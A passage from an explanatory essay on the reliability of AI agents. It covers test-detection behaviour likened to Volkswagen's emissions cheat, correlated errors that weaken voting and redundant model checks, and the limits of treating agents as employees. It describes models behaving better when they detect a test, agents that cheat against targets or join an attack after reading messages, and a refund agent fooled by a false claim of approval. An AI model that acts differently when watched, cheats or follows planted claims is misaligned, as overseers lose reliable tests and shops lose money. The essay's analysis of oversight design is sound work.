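Ordinary software has also behaved better when it detected a test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. People at the company had designed the deception, so investigators could look for the code and for those responsible. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, there may be no such code to find,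 and its developers may never have intended the behaviour.

In both cases, passing the test shows only how the system behaves when it detects a test. Regulators have replaced the old laboratory test with tests that include driving the car on ordinary roads. The shop could likewise check a sample of its real refunds instead of relying only on invented customers.

### Why two checks may fail together

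Backup parts like the Cybertruck's second steering motor help most when failures are independent. Bias and variance help explain when redundancy works for a model.

Suppose the refund agent drafts each email three times and the harness sends the version that most of the drafts agree on. If each draft has a 2% chance of promising the money too early, and the drafts err independently, at least two will make that mistake about 0.12% of the time. But if a message about a colleague's approval fools the agent in 90% of runs, the majority will be wrong 97% of the time, so voting makes this failure slightly more common. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias didn't change.

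Using different models seems a natural way to avoid shared mistakes. Software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped the same of N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a vote among their outputs decides the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

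The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs were very good, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these.

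*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points, even though different companies' agents had written them in different languages.

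Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. But one very poor program caused more than half of the individual failures. Much of the benefit came from outvoting that program, since the average for a single program would have been about 173 without it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial benefit on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% if the same model wrote all three.

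Models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In one set of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

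Later measurements show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models made predictions about shares, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time. A single model was right about 60% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy. A majority of independent models of the same quality would have been right 64.9% of the time.

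The effect is larger when engineers rely on a very low failure rate. Suppose the shop has three models check every refund, and each wrongly approves 1 in 100 dishonest requests. A bad refund goes through only if all three approve it. If they err independently, this happens to one dishonest request in a million (0.01³). Now suppose half of each model's errors come from messages that fool all three. If s is the share of such messages and q is each model's error rate on the others,

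P(all three approve) = s + (1 − s)q³

With s = 0.005 and q ≈ 0.005, the result is almost exactly 0.005, or one in 200. Each model still has a 1% error rate, but the combined error rate is 5,000 times higher than in the first calculation.

The shop would do better to add a different kind of check, such as code that reads the return status from the warehouse's database. A story about a colleague has no effect on this code, so it shares few causes of failure with the models. But if the warehouse scans the wrong parcel, the code and the models will all receive the same false record.

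### The agent as an employee

If agents can have aims, it may seem better to think of them as employees or some other kind of mind, which helps predict several things that the software analogy misses. An employee with an unreasonable target may cheat, and may keep cheating after a manager closes one loophole. New employees often copy the people around them, much as agents joined the attack on Hugging Face soon after reading the messages. Explaining the reasons for a rule can also work better than giving examples of it, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained Claude.

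The picture also suggests applying controls that companies already use, such as audits and a second signature on large payments, to agents. However, a second signature from another copy of the same model is a much weaker check than one from a person.

But comparing agents to people gives misleading expectations about their mistakes. In a January 2025 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that people tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, or when they are tired or distracted. Someone who can't do calculus will get many calculus questions wrong and will often admit to not knowing the answer. A language model's mistakes, they wrote, seem to come at random, and it states wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Organisations have designed many of their safeguards to catch human mistakes, so those safeguards may miss a model's.

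Calling these failures "random" now looks too strong, because Claude Opus 5's failures on business tasks were concentrated in particular tasks, and different models often choose the same wrong answer. But the essay is right that people find it hard to guess where agents will fail. A manager who has seen an employee handle a complicated insurance claim can reasonably trust that person with a simple refund. The same inference is risky for an agent, since the best models still get some questions wrong that nearly everybody finds easy.

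Comparing an agent to an employee misleads in other ways too. An employee who loses the shop's money will probably remember it and may worry about losing the job, but an agent with fixed weights will start its next run unchanged unless something about the mistake reaches its context. Threatening the agent with dismissal only adds text to that context. A thousand copies of an agent may also all misread the same email at about the same time, because they don't vary as a thousand human employees would.

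Schneier and Sanders also noticed that some tricks for manipulating people, such as pretending to be somebody else, work on models. The shop can therefore use both views when dealing with the customer who claims that a colleague approved the refund. Its experience with staff suggests that the story might fool the agent, and an engineer can make the refund tool require a recorded approval, whatever the customer tells the agent.
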